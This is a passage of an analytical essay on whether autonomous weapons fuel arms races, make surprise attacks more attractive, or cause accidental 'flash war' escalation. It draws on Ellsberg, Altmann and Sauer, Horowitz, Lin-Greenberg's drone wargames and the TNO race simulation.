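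A race also needs a second participant. China's government announced a 7.2 per cent rise in its defence budget for 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for a race. The published budget does not show how much goes to autonomous weapons, and many foreign analysts believe the true total is higher. On the announced figures, the United States might soon exceed that threshold, but China would not.

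American officials do not describe their programme simply as an answer to China. When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he presented it as a lesson from Ukraine, as Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. American plans also include swarms of uncrewed boats to resist a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset. But planning against a country is different from responding to what it has deployed, and none of these accounts attributes the American increase to a Chinese autonomous weapon.

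Announcements also say little about what armies have. The table separates plans, demonstrations and weapons in use.

| Country | System | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones, later millions | Announced, October 2026 | Oliverio |
| United States | Autonomous Warfare Command | Announced, September 2026; needs legislation, with a target date of 1 October 2027 | Vincent |
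| United States | Orca, a long-range uncrewed submarine | Demonstrated by 2024 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
| United States | LUCAS, a one-way attack drone | First used in combat in March 2026, against Iran | Verkkouutiset |
| China | Jetank, a large drone that carries a swarm of small ones | Demonstrated by 2024 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
| China | JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed patrol ship | Demonstrated by 2024 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
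| Russia | Lancet, with onboard target recognition | In combat use in Ukraine | Kempkey and colleagues |
| Ukraine | Saker Scout, a small four-rotor drone | Deployed by 2024 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
| Russia and Ukraine | Fully autonomous swarms | In development; not fielded by August 2026 | Kempkey and colleagues |

Few of these entries are clearly autonomous weapons. A one-way attack drone crashes into its target, but it may fly to coordinates that a person entered or follow a pilot's commands. LUCAS is a copy of the Iranian Shahed, and Verkkouutiset does not report that it selects its own targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' wider list draws on public information from 2019 to 2024 and includes drones, ships and planning software. Four of the 12 American entries and all 4 Russian entries were in use, while all 3 Chinese entries had reached only the demonstration stage. China may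 have fielded others since, or kept some secret.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The clearest cycle of action and reaction is between Russia and Ukraine, where autonomy can let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts its radio link, an advantage that has little to do with speed. Pilots steer many of the small attack drones there by radio while watching video from the drone. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. The noise is strongest near the jammer, which usually stands close to whatever it protects, so the pilot tends to lose contact in the last part of the attack.

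A drone with a camera and a computer that can recognise its target does not need contact with its operator in the last seconds of an attack. Wider jamming by one side therefore makes onboard targeting more useful to the other. If enough drones can finish an attack alone, jamming loses much of its value and the defender has to turn to nets, guns or interceptor drones. Altmann and Sauer described this advantage when they wrote that a weapon without a control link would be safe from disruption and hijacking.

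Militaries can respond to jamming without building autonomous weapons. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. Altmann and Sauer also mention relaying the signal over short distances through a chain of stations or aircraft. A pilot can also choose a target and let the computer follow it, which makes the drone more like a Javelin missile than a Harpy. But the change from following a chosen vehicle to choosing one may be small, since both use the same camera and computer.

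Kempkey and colleagues report that by August 2026, Russia and Ukraine had used the war to develop drone autonomy, swarm tactics and countermeasures to each other's electronic warfare, and had cut development cycles from years to months. Ukraine's Avengers system scanned drone footage and flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. A person or another system has to act on what it finds.

The war is good evidence that rivals under attack will react quickly to each other, but weaker evidence about rivals at peace, who can wait and may not know which countermeasures matter. Wallace's critics raised a similar objection to his counting countries that were already fighting.

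Lessons from Russia and Ukraine reach other countries. Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, and that experience with Iranian Shahed drones in Ukraine contributed to weapons that the Houthis and Hezbollah later received. Countries also copy their enemies' designs, as the United States did with the Shahed. These cases mainly involved copying a cheap aircraft, although Altmann and Sauer expected software to spread most easily. Copied software would be harder for outsiders to notice.

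Kempkey and colleagues are almost certain that such wars speed the development and spread of military AI. They leave open whether the result is an arms race or parallel modernisation, and whether it makes war between great powers more likely.

### A simulated race

Wilmes and van Waas (2024), in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*, built a simulation at TNO, a Dutch research institute, to find out when such a race would occur. It has two countries, a leader with a larger economy and better weapons and a rival whose economy grows faster. They started from a 1984 computer version of Richardson's equations and added budgets, technology, delays in buying weapons, and errors of about 25 per cent in judging the other side's strength.

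In each simulated year, each country estimates how many autonomous systems its rival has, decides how large a margin over the rival it wants, and orders more if it falls short. New systems arrive after a delay and old ones wear out. Wilmes and van Waas ran the simulation 5,000 times over 30 years, varying the uncertain quantities between runs. They counted a run as an arms race if either country's defence spending rose by more than 50 per cent within five years, which is equivalent to about 8.4 per cent a year.

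About 40 per cent of the runs became races, although the paper's abstract says most did. In 79 per cent of the races, both countries increased spending rapidly. Races were more likely when the countries reacted quickly to each other, which fits Richardson's condition. The rising country also gained from starting late, because more of its systems used the latest technology while the leader still had many older ones.

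The simulation then tested two kinds of policy. Under the first, both countries agreed to let a system carry out its own suggestion only after a person approved it. Under the second, the leader restricted its rival's access to funding, components and scientists. The winner was the country with the more effective autonomous force after 30 years. The last column of the table combines the runs with and without a race.

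| Policy | Runs that became races | Leader wins after a race | Leader wins without a race | Leader wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Agreed limit on autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| Leader obstructs its rival | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Both obstruct each other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

Wilmes and van Waas warn that the limit on autonomy is bad for the leader, which wins only 12 per cent of races under it. But in their runs the limit also reduced the number of races by more than a quarter, so the leader's overall chance of winning hardly changed. The remaining races could have been more intense, however, and they argue that such a limit may even be counterproductive because it turns a competition over quality into one over numbers.

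The percentages show what share of the chosen combinations of assumptions produced a race, not how likely a race is. The authors call some of those combinations unrealistic. The model leaves out war, diplomacy, allies and the difference between offensive and defensive weapons. It also assumes that obstruction works and costs nothing, although the methods considered include propaganda campaigns and the assassination of scientists.

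The model treats human control only as an expense. The leader's ethical standards require more operators for each system and longer training, but the simulated weapons never attack the wrong target or fail for lack of supervision. A country that reduces supervision therefore saves money without any drawback. This assumption largely explains the finding that the country with less human control tends to win, so the finding is a poor reason for the leader to reconsider its standards, which the paper suggests it might do.

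### Why a competitor might give up safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model in *Racing to the Precipice* around the risk of accidents. It describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they wrote that it could apply to other technology races. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

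The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between the two teams. If enmity is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.4 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the second team can win with a safety just below 0.1. It would then have an almost 10 per cent chance of success, which it prefers to losing because losing is worth nothing. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team cannot win even with no safety. The leader's highest safe choice against being overtaken is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

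The same reasoning gives a rule for other levels of enmity. Let s be the leader's safety, Δ its lead and e the enmity. The second team can overtake with a safety just below s − Δ, and overtaking is worth about the same amount to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore overtakes if s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently if s > Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.

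The model's most surprising result is that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that may each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. If both teams know every capability, the average chance is 67 per cent, because teams that find they are nearly level cut safety to almost nothing. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent without this information and 83 per cent with it.

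This result does not always hold in the model. When enmity is low and skill matters little compared with taking risks, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. The model also covers only information about capability. It does not include a team learning that its rival tests thoroughly, which might make the team less afraid to do the same. The result is therefore a reason for caution about revealing how close a race is, but not about revealing how carefully each side tests.

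Competition over weapons differs from the race that Armstrong and colleagues imagined because it has no finish line. A country whose drones fall behind this year can catch up next year, so coming second is less harmful and there is less pressure to cut safety. The pressure is much higher during a war, when a country whose weapons are inferior for a few months may lose territory and lives.

### Whether armed forces still test their weapons

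Armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, since an unreliable drone might attack its own side. Altmann and Sauer think the danger of fast-moving friendly fire gives militaries a reason to keep people involved in the decision. Scharre writes that military specifications often make equipment tougher than its commercial equivalent, even when this reduces performance.

This reply does not refute Armstrong and colleagues. The teams in their model also want to avoid disaster, but still take risks because losing seems as bad. The reply helps only if a military can accept the delay and can tell whether its weapon is safe. Scharre's evidence on both points is mixed. Because of schedule pressure, the American programme for the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed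 19 service members. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

The Pentagon was not racing a foreign rival when it developed the V-22. The program's history therefore shows that a military can neglect testing without an arms race, but it cannot show how much a race would increase that neglect. Scharre's other military example, the F-35 fighter, took 25 years from conception to deployment and still went into production before its first test flight, so slow procurement evidently does not guarantee careful testing.

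Machine learning makes it harder to know whether a weapon is ready, so a commander who wants a reliable weapon may have no good way of recognising an unreliable one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that engineers may not be able to determine why a model chose a target, and that repeatedly tuning it for one test area can make it perform worse elsewhere. A 2019 RAND study cited by Scharre found that Pentagon testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications".

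Recent American policy has put more weight on speed. In an order on bringing AI into military systems, quoted by the online journal Lawfare, Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here means the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. The order concerns military AI in general, but it is close to the choice in *Racing to the Precipice* to accept a greater risk of failure in order to avoid coming second. Scharre warned in 2021 that talk of an arms race could itself encourage other states to take shortcuts.

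In a May 2025 memorandum, Hegseth had also ordered a cut of roughly half to the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose Pentagon office assesses whether new weapons, including autonomous ones, work under realistic conditions. He said the office was doing redundant work. The order is evidence of less independent checking, although the armed services also run their own tests. It is not evidence that competition with China or Russia caused the reduction.

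However, The Cipher Brief reports that the Republican leaders of the armed services committees, Senator Roger Wicker and Representative Mike Rogers, warned against such large changes without a strategy for ethical and operational oversight. Kempkey and colleagues think it is plausible that war pushes armies to deploy poorly controlled AI, but that this depends heavily on how much speed and capability an army must give up for safety, and on how strongly it prefers predictable weapons.

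A war can also improve weapons by exposing their faults. Russian and Ukrainian engineers can learn within days that a drone misses its targets or fails in snow, and then modify it. The United States and China get much less feedback on how their weapons would perform against each other. If they cut peacetime testing, they could see large numbers of failures for the first time in a crisis between them.

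## Whether autonomous weapons make deliberate attack more attractive

Two governments that both want peace can still go to war if each believes the other is about to attack. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied this danger for RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US military. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether fear could multiply between two rational opponents. One side fears an attack. The other knows this and worries that its frightened rival will strike first to be safe. The first side can work that out too, so it now has more to fear.

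### How much fear it takes

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg, another RAND economist, worked out how likely a government must think an enemy attack is before it prefers to strike first. He was writing about all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but the reasoning applies to any surprise attack. Let peace have a value of zero, let *a* be what a state loses if it strikes first, including the damage from whatever the enemy can still fire back, and let *b* be what it loses if the enemy strikes first. If the state thinks the enemy will attack with probability *q*, its expected loss is *q* × *b* if it waits and *a* if it strikes. It therefore prefers to strike when *q* is greater than *a*/*b*, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk.

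Suppose the government would lose 50 by striking first and 60 by being struck. The threshold is 50/60, or 83 per cent, so the government would hold back even if it thought an attack was much more likely than not. If it would lose only 20 by striking first and 100 by being struck, the threshold is 20 per cent. It would then expect to lose less by attacking even if it were almost 80 per cent sure that its rival would do nothing.

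Mutual fear leads to attack more easily when thresholds are low. Suppose two rivals have thresholds of 20 per cent, and each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack out of hostility. That risk is too low to make either strike. But if each also sees a 15 per cent chance that a rival with no hostile plans will attack because it is more frightened than it looks, the total risk rises to 23.5 per cent, and both prefer to strike. With thresholds of 83 per cent, the same suspicion would make no difference. Ellsberg suggested that the interaction Schelling described matters most when both thresholds are low.

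To raise the Soviet threshold, Ellsberg favoured American weapons that could survive an attack but would add little to America's ability to launch one, such as missiles on submarines or on vehicles that keep moving. If the United States could always retaliate, striking first would leave the Soviet Union almost as badly off as being struck, and the threshold would approach 100 per cent.

His example of a bad choice was a plan to put unprotected, slow-firing missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would add little to the damage it would suffer if it struck first. But they would do great damage if the United States fired first. They would therefore raise b sharply and a only slightly, which would lower the Soviet threshold.

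An army that keeps thousands of attack drones in a few warehouses creates the same problem. The drones are dangerous if the army launches them first and easy to destroy if it does not, which gives the rival a reason to attack first. The same drones scattered among hundreds of trucks would be much less tempting to attack. An autonomous weapon's effect on the threshold for attack depends partly on where its owner keeps it.

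No government can measure a, b or q precisely, and the framework omits every option between waiting and all-out attack. Ellsberg described it as at most a machine for asking useful questions.

### What swarms change

Altmann and Sauer give three reasons why autonomous weapons would make a planned attack more tempting. The attacker risks fewer soldiers, the weapons can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm is hard to stop because it can come from many directions at once and carry on after losing some of its members. In October 2016 the Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, which are small enough for fighter jets to release in flight. A drone of that size can carry a few hundred grams at most, but Altmann and Sauer point out that this could be enough to kill a political leader or damage sensitive equipment.

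Their claim is about the combined effect of these features. They do not think any one of them would transform military decisions, and they accept that leaders will not necessarily use a weapon more because it is cheap. Ellsberg's threshold helps to show which features matter most.

Replacing soldiers with machines saves lives whether a state attacks or is attacked, so it lowers both a and b. The threshold doesn't change if both fall by the same proportion, but it drops if both fall by the same amount, because a is smaller than b. Cheaper weapons have a similar effect. Overwhelming the enemy's defences lowers the threshold more, because it reduces a by leaving the enemy with less to fire back and raises b by making it worse to be the side that waited. The figures in the table are invented to show the direction of each change.

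| Change | Cost of striking first (a) | Cost of being struck (b) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 60 | 83% |
| Machines halve the losses either way | 25 | 30 | 83% |
| Machines save 30 either way | 20 | 30 | 67% |
| Swarms overwhelm both sides' defences | 30 | 80 | 38% |
| Surviving weapons make heavy retaliation almost certain | 58 | 60 | 97% |

Most of the danger in a crisis therefore comes from the possibility that swarms could get through defenses and destroy the forces that would retaliate. Saving soldiers' lives matters more when a leader who does not fear attack sees something to gain by using force.

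### Submarines, mobile missiles and command posts

Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could attack the forces a nuclear power would use to retaliate (its second-strike capability), including the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, the systems that command them, and exposed parts such as antennas, sensors and air intakes. Autonomous underwater vehicles could also search for submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Altmann and Sauer note that it makes little difference to deterrence whether such a vehicle carries a weapon or only reports the submarine's position to something that does. An attacker might have little confidence in destroying all of these forces, but they think the mere possibility would make nuclear rivals more nervous.

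Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, is less sure. He wrote about autonomous weapons and deterrence in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he sets out the case for concern and then the practical obstacles.

Many land-based nuclear missiles are carried on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. Drones could watch for these trucks continuously, and software could combine data from many sensors quickly enough to track the trucks almost in real time. At sea, a state could place sensors in narrow waters that submarines have to cross, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

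Horowitz replies that after finding a truck, the attacker still has to pass its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to get there. At 40 kilometres an hour, a truck travels 10 kilometres in 15 minutes. The attacker must locate and reach every truck at once, perhaps across a very large country, while the enemy is trying to hide them. Submarines are also hard to track, because underwater vehicles have little room for batteries and can barely communicate through seawater. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take a huge number of sensors.

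The delay is a smaller obstacle for an autonomous weapon than for a missile launched from another country, because a drone circling over a search area can attack any truck it recognises without first reporting the truck's position. The drone would still have to cross defended airspace and survive there for hours, and the attacker would need to destroy every truck. Suppose a country has 50 missile trucks and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average two or three trucks survive, and the attacker has only about an 8 per cent chance of destroying all 50.

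Command systems are more worrying by this reasoning because there are fewer targets. If a country could launch its missiles only through five command posts, an attacker with the same 95 per cent chance of destroying each one would have a 77 per cent chance of destroying all five. Horowitz adds that where one command system serves both nuclear and conventional forces, a conventional war could endanger the nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose such a war very quickly may also decide to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire, although both make a mistaken launch more likely.

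In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small attack drones into Russia on trucks and used them to hit bombers, including nuclear-capable types, parked at several air bases. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The raid is good evidence that a weaker state can surprise a nuclear power with cheap drones. It does little to show that anyone could disarm a nuclear power, because Russia could still have retaliated with its submarines and land-based missiles, and submarines are far harder to find than aircraft parked in the open.

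### Confidence as the deciding factor

Horowitz concludes that AI's effect on stability will depend mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike forces. A government that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to risk using unproven AI in its nuclear forces, while one that is unsure may accept a less reliable system for its potential speed or endurance. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting than the United States does. He suggests that Russia's interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers reflects its belief that its conventional forces are weaker.

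Horowitz acknowledges that hardly any evidence exists yet, since states have only begun to bring modern AI into their nuclear forces. His prediction also concerns a state's use of AI in its own nuclear forces, so it applies only indirectly to conventional swarms that threaten another state's. A state that trusts its submarines today may lose that confidence if a rival deploys many autonomous vehicles in the ocean. Horowitz, like Altmann and Sauer, would consider that loss of confidence dangerous, but they differ on how likely autonomous weapons are to cause it.

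Autonomous weapons can make a deliberate attack more attractive even if they do not work. Horowitz thinks that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, before their expectations become roughly accurate. He considers the early period the most dangerous, partly because a military that overrates its surveillance may take more chances in a crisis. An attacker that wrongly believes its drones can find every missile truck has the same incentive to strike as one that is right. The defender may also overestimate the drones and fear for trucks that are safe.

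### Whether cheap drones favour defenders

Outside the nuclear forces, the question is the one Jervis asked about every weapon, whether it favors attackers or defenders. Cheap drones may help defenders, because an army that wants to take ground has to bring vehicles and soldiers into the open, where drones can find and hit them, while the defenders can stay dug in. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones in enormous numbers, and for long stretches of the war the front line moved very little. Mines, artillery and shortages of trained soldiers also contributed to this, so it is hard to say how much was due to drones.

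Surveillance also makes surprise harder. Mahnken, Sharp and Kim called this "deterrence by detection" in 2020. Drones that watch a border reveal a rival's preparations, so the other side can position its forces and the rival has less reason to attack. In Ellsberg's terms, early detection makes the outcome of striking first worse for the attacker. A drone with only a camera can provide this warning, so the effect does not require weapons that choose their own targets.

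Altmann and Sauer expected swarms to help attackers, but acknowledged that nobody could yet tell whether swarms would prevail over countermeasures such as lasers, microwaves, jammers, nets and trained hunting birds. The political scientist Jason Lyall argued in 2020 that cheap drones make it easier for states to reopen frozen conflicts, because drones offer a way to break a stalemate.

Much of this disagreement can be resolved by distinguishing between the attacker's aims. To take and hold territory, an attacker has to move people under the defender's drones, but it can destroy an air base, a radar or a headquarters without doing so, as Ukraine's raid on the Russian bombers showed. The same technology could therefore make conquest harder and raids easier.

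The raids matter more for crisis stability, because each side fears losing its forces on the first day of a surprise attack. But a raid is worth less to an attacker whose army cannot advance afterwards, and a government that expects a long stalemate with heavy losses has less reason to start a war. Kempkey and colleagues think the effect of military AI competition on the risk of great-power war depends partly on whether the new technologies favour attack or defence, and they leave that question open.

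### Whether leaders use machines more readily

Leaders also attack for gain, without fearing an attack themselves. Striking first then leaves the state better off than peace (in Ellsberg's terms, *a* is below zero), so reassuring it about its rival's intentions will not prevent an attack. The worry about uncrewed forces is that they make more of these attacks look worthwhile.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a year before the paper on military AI regulation discussed earlier. They reason that the deaths of a country's own soldiers make an offensive war politically damaging for its leaders, and that autonomous weapons can take over many of those soldiers' roles. They conclude that leaders who use these weapons face less political damage from starting or expanding a war,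 and that some will start wars they would otherwise have avoided.

When autonomous weapons replace soldiers, a war of aggression against a much weaker country meets less opposition at home. Small clashes between equals also become more common, and any of them could grow. Simmons-Edler and colleagues accept that each war might kill fewer people, but argue that more wars could offset the reduction. They also assume that the weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, which they consider optimistic. Their argument does not depend on the weapons malfunctioning, and it becomes stronger the better the weapons are at replacing soldiers.

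They add that a country unable to kill the attacker's soldiers may turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on civilians to make the attacker suffer. This partly counts against their conclusion, because a leader who expects drone attacks abroad to be answered with bombs at home still expects people at home to die, and may be more careful. If the leader doesn't foresee this, the war will start anyway and those deaths will come later.

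There are also reasons to doubt the first premise, that fewer casualties reduce the political risk of war. Altmann and Sauer think this applies especially in democracies, and a government that can suppress protest gains less politically from sparing its soldiers. Even in the United States, some research suggests that the public cares more about a war's aims and chance of success than about casualties.

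Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not test their argument, but there is some evidence for it. Earlier studies found that American presidents, national security officials and members of the public were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Altmann and Sauer also wrote that wargames had recently confirmed the link, citing a 2016 exercise by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), but "confirmed" is too strong. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* describes a game meant to explore how different actors might use drones and how others might respond, and such games are better for suggesting ideas than for testing them.

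### Losing a drone and losing a crew

How a confrontation develops after a government sends a drone depends on how that government reacts if someone shoots the drone down. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected governments to react mildly, because losing a drone gives them less reason to destroy the weapons that shot it down and angers people less than the death of a crew.

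Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this with 28 people with military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams of three to five. Each team played an American military planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional hostile country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over a neighbouring US ally, also fictional. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

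| What the teams recommended or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crewed aircraft (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| An operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only if easy | 2 |
| Worry that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worry about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one said. But they also proposed protests at the United Nations, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, because most of them feared that doing nothing would invite another attack. After the loss of the crew, an army colonel announced that "the gloves are off". His team and the other two chose to strike, although they picked targets that would limit Katunian deaths.

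Only seven teams played, but all three in the crewed group proposed strikes and none of the other four did. If three teams would have proposed strikes whatever Katunia had shot down, the chance that all three would be in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. It is harder to know what caused the difference, because the two aircraft differed in more than their crews. An MC-12 costs about $17 million and a Predator about $4 million. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft also had to respond to four deaths, so it is impossible to separate the effect of having people on board from the effect of their deaths in these games.

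Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers, who read a similar story about the loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft and chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. The pilot of the crewed aircraft died in some versions and was captured or rescued in others. On average the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

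Both experiments used Americans with military backgrounds and involved a single unarmed aircraft, and neither had an opponent who could respond. Lin-Greenberg expects a country's patience to run out if it keeps losing drones, especially if it has few of them.

### The 2019 shoot-down and other cases

Lin-Greenberg's *Game of Drones* described the wargames in January 2019. A real example followed on 20 June, when Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large naval surveillance drone worth about $130 million. Relations were already tense because President Donald Trump had withdrawn from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The United States responded with a cyberattack but did not bomb Iran. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

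The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, the war did not widen. Trump's remark supports that, and the price of the Global Hawk counts against the idea that governments accept the loss of drones only because they are cheap. But the United States came closer to striking Iran than the wargames would suggest, since all four drone teams had rejected strikes and the real government prepared them. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on three sites after hearing that 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The lives he considered at the last moment were Iranian, and they would have been at risk whatever Iran had shot down.

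The American response to the loss of a drone in March 2023 also fits this pattern. A Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and the drone went down. The United States protested and kept flying over the area, but did not attack Russian forces. But it might have shown the same restraint after losing a crew, because Russia had nuclear weapons and was already at war in nearby Ukraine.

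Russia responded more forcefully to losing a crewed jet than to losing a drone when Turkey shot down one of each in 2015. It publicly ignored the loss of the drone in October, but after losing the jet in November, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. This is the closest real-world parallel to Lin-Greenberg's experiment, although the jet was also the second Russian aircraft that Turkey had shot down in two months. Governments do not always strike back when a crew is killed. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

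### More uses of force, each less likely to escalate

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) accepts both that leaders use machines more readily and that lost machines provoke less retaliation, arguing that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to grow into a larger war. Because leaders lose little when a drone is destroyed, they are more willing to send it and less willing to fight over it. A talk by Lin-Greenberg, reported by the Pardee School under the same title, describes the greater willingness to send drones as a moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they bear fewer of the consequences.

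Whether the total risk of war rises or falls depends on the size of each effect. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk that small conflicts will draw in great powers by multiplying how often such conflicts occur by the chance that they escalate. The same method works here. Suppose two rivals have 10 confrontations in a decade with crewed aircraft, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a war. The expected number of wars is one. If drones triple the number of confrontations and cut the chance to 3 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.9, but if they cut the chance only to 5 per cent, it rises to 1.5. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to say which example is closer to reality. The wargames recorded what officers would recommend after one loss, and the studies of public and official support recorded willingness, not the number of operations that followed.

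The comparison in the wargames also holds only where a drone replaces a crewed aircraft, a condition on which Lin-Greenberg builds his theory. If a government would never have risked a crew on the flight, the alternative to the drone was no flight, so even a small chance of escalation adds to the risk. Rivals can also respond to the lower stakes. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they believed its owner would not retaliate.

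His experiments cover governments that have lost a machine, but a government attacked with autonomous weapons may lose far more. If a swarm kills the crews at an air base, it makes no difference to their government that the drones were uncrewed. A war in which both sides lose only machines may stay small, but the surprise attack that Altmann and Sauer describe would target leaders, command posts and nuclear forces.

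## Whether fast automated systems could escalate a conflict by accident

A war could also start without anyone deciding to attack. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Paul Scharre called this a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading programs have sent share prices tumbling within minutes. Altmann and Sauer make the argument in more detail. It has four premises:

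1. Opposing autonomous weapons would react to each other faster than people could intervene.
2. Nobody can test beforehand how the two sides' weapons will interact.
3. A false signal can make one side's weapons respond, and the other side's weapons will then be responding to a real attack.
4. No authority stands above both sides and can halt them together.

If all four are true, a flash of sunlight could start a battle during a standoff, or enlarge a small one, before any leader knew about it. Altmann and Sauer accept that this would not happen against an enemy without such weapons.

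A harmless example of accidental escalation comes from online shopping. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook reached $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers had left pricing to software. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's. The other seller's program set its price at about 0.998 times the first's, to be slightly cheaper. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At one round a day, a $100 book would pass $20 million in 52 days. Nobody had bought the book by the time one of the sellers noticed.

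Neither pricing rule looks dangerous alone. As in Richardson's equations, the outcome depends on the two reactions multiplied together, and each seller knew only one of them. A military has the same problem. Testing its weapons against captured drones, or against its best guess at the enemy's software, will expose some dangerous combinations. But the enemy will not share its software for testing, and can change it the day after a test.

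### Ten seconds between two swarms

Suppose two rivals in a crisis each keep a swarm of 100 small drones circling on their own side of a border, with one kilometre between the swarms. The drones fly at 50 metres a second and attack by ramming. They are allowed to fight back, including against the ground posts that control the other swarm. One operator on each side can order the whole swarm to stop. These figures are invented, but the false signal in this example comes from Altmann and Sauer, who suggest that a system could mistake sun glint for a rocket's flame.

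| Time | What the drones do | What a person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Days before | Patrol | Commanders could keep the swarms farther apart, or forbid attacks without approval |
| 0 seconds | A northern drone mistakes a flash of sunlight for a rocket launch | Nothing, because nobody knows |
| 0.2 seconds | The northern swarm sends 10 drones to attack, and an alert appears on its operator's screen | Nothing, because the operator has not read the alert |
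| 0.5 seconds | The southern swarm detects the 10 drones and sends 30 against them | Nothing, for the same reason |
| 3 seconds | The two groups approach each other at 100 metres a second | The northern operator could order a stop, but 30 drones are now approaching |
| 10 seconds | The first drones collide | Either operator could stop one swarm, but not both |
| 30 seconds | Surviving southern drones hit a northern control post and kill its crew | Northern commanders could hold back their other forces |
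| 10 minutes | Most of the drones are destroyed or out of power | Leaders could call each other and decline to go further |

The northern operator has about seven seconds between noticing the alert and the first collision. More time would help only if the operator could use it to find out whether the launch was real. By then the southern attack is real, so stopping the northern swarm is safe only if the southern operator also stops the southern swarm.

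Commanders make the most important decisions days earlier, when they set patrol distances and rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. If the swarms had patrolled 20 kilometres apart, they would have needed 200 seconds to meet, which is long enough to check a recording and perhaps make a call. A rule that let the drones dodge but required approval for a counter-attack would have ended the exchange after the first northern attack. But a swarm that waits for approval may lose most of its drones to a real attack, so a rule that prevents accidents can make a deliberate first strike more rewarding. Altmann and Sauer expect militaries to choose speed for this reason.

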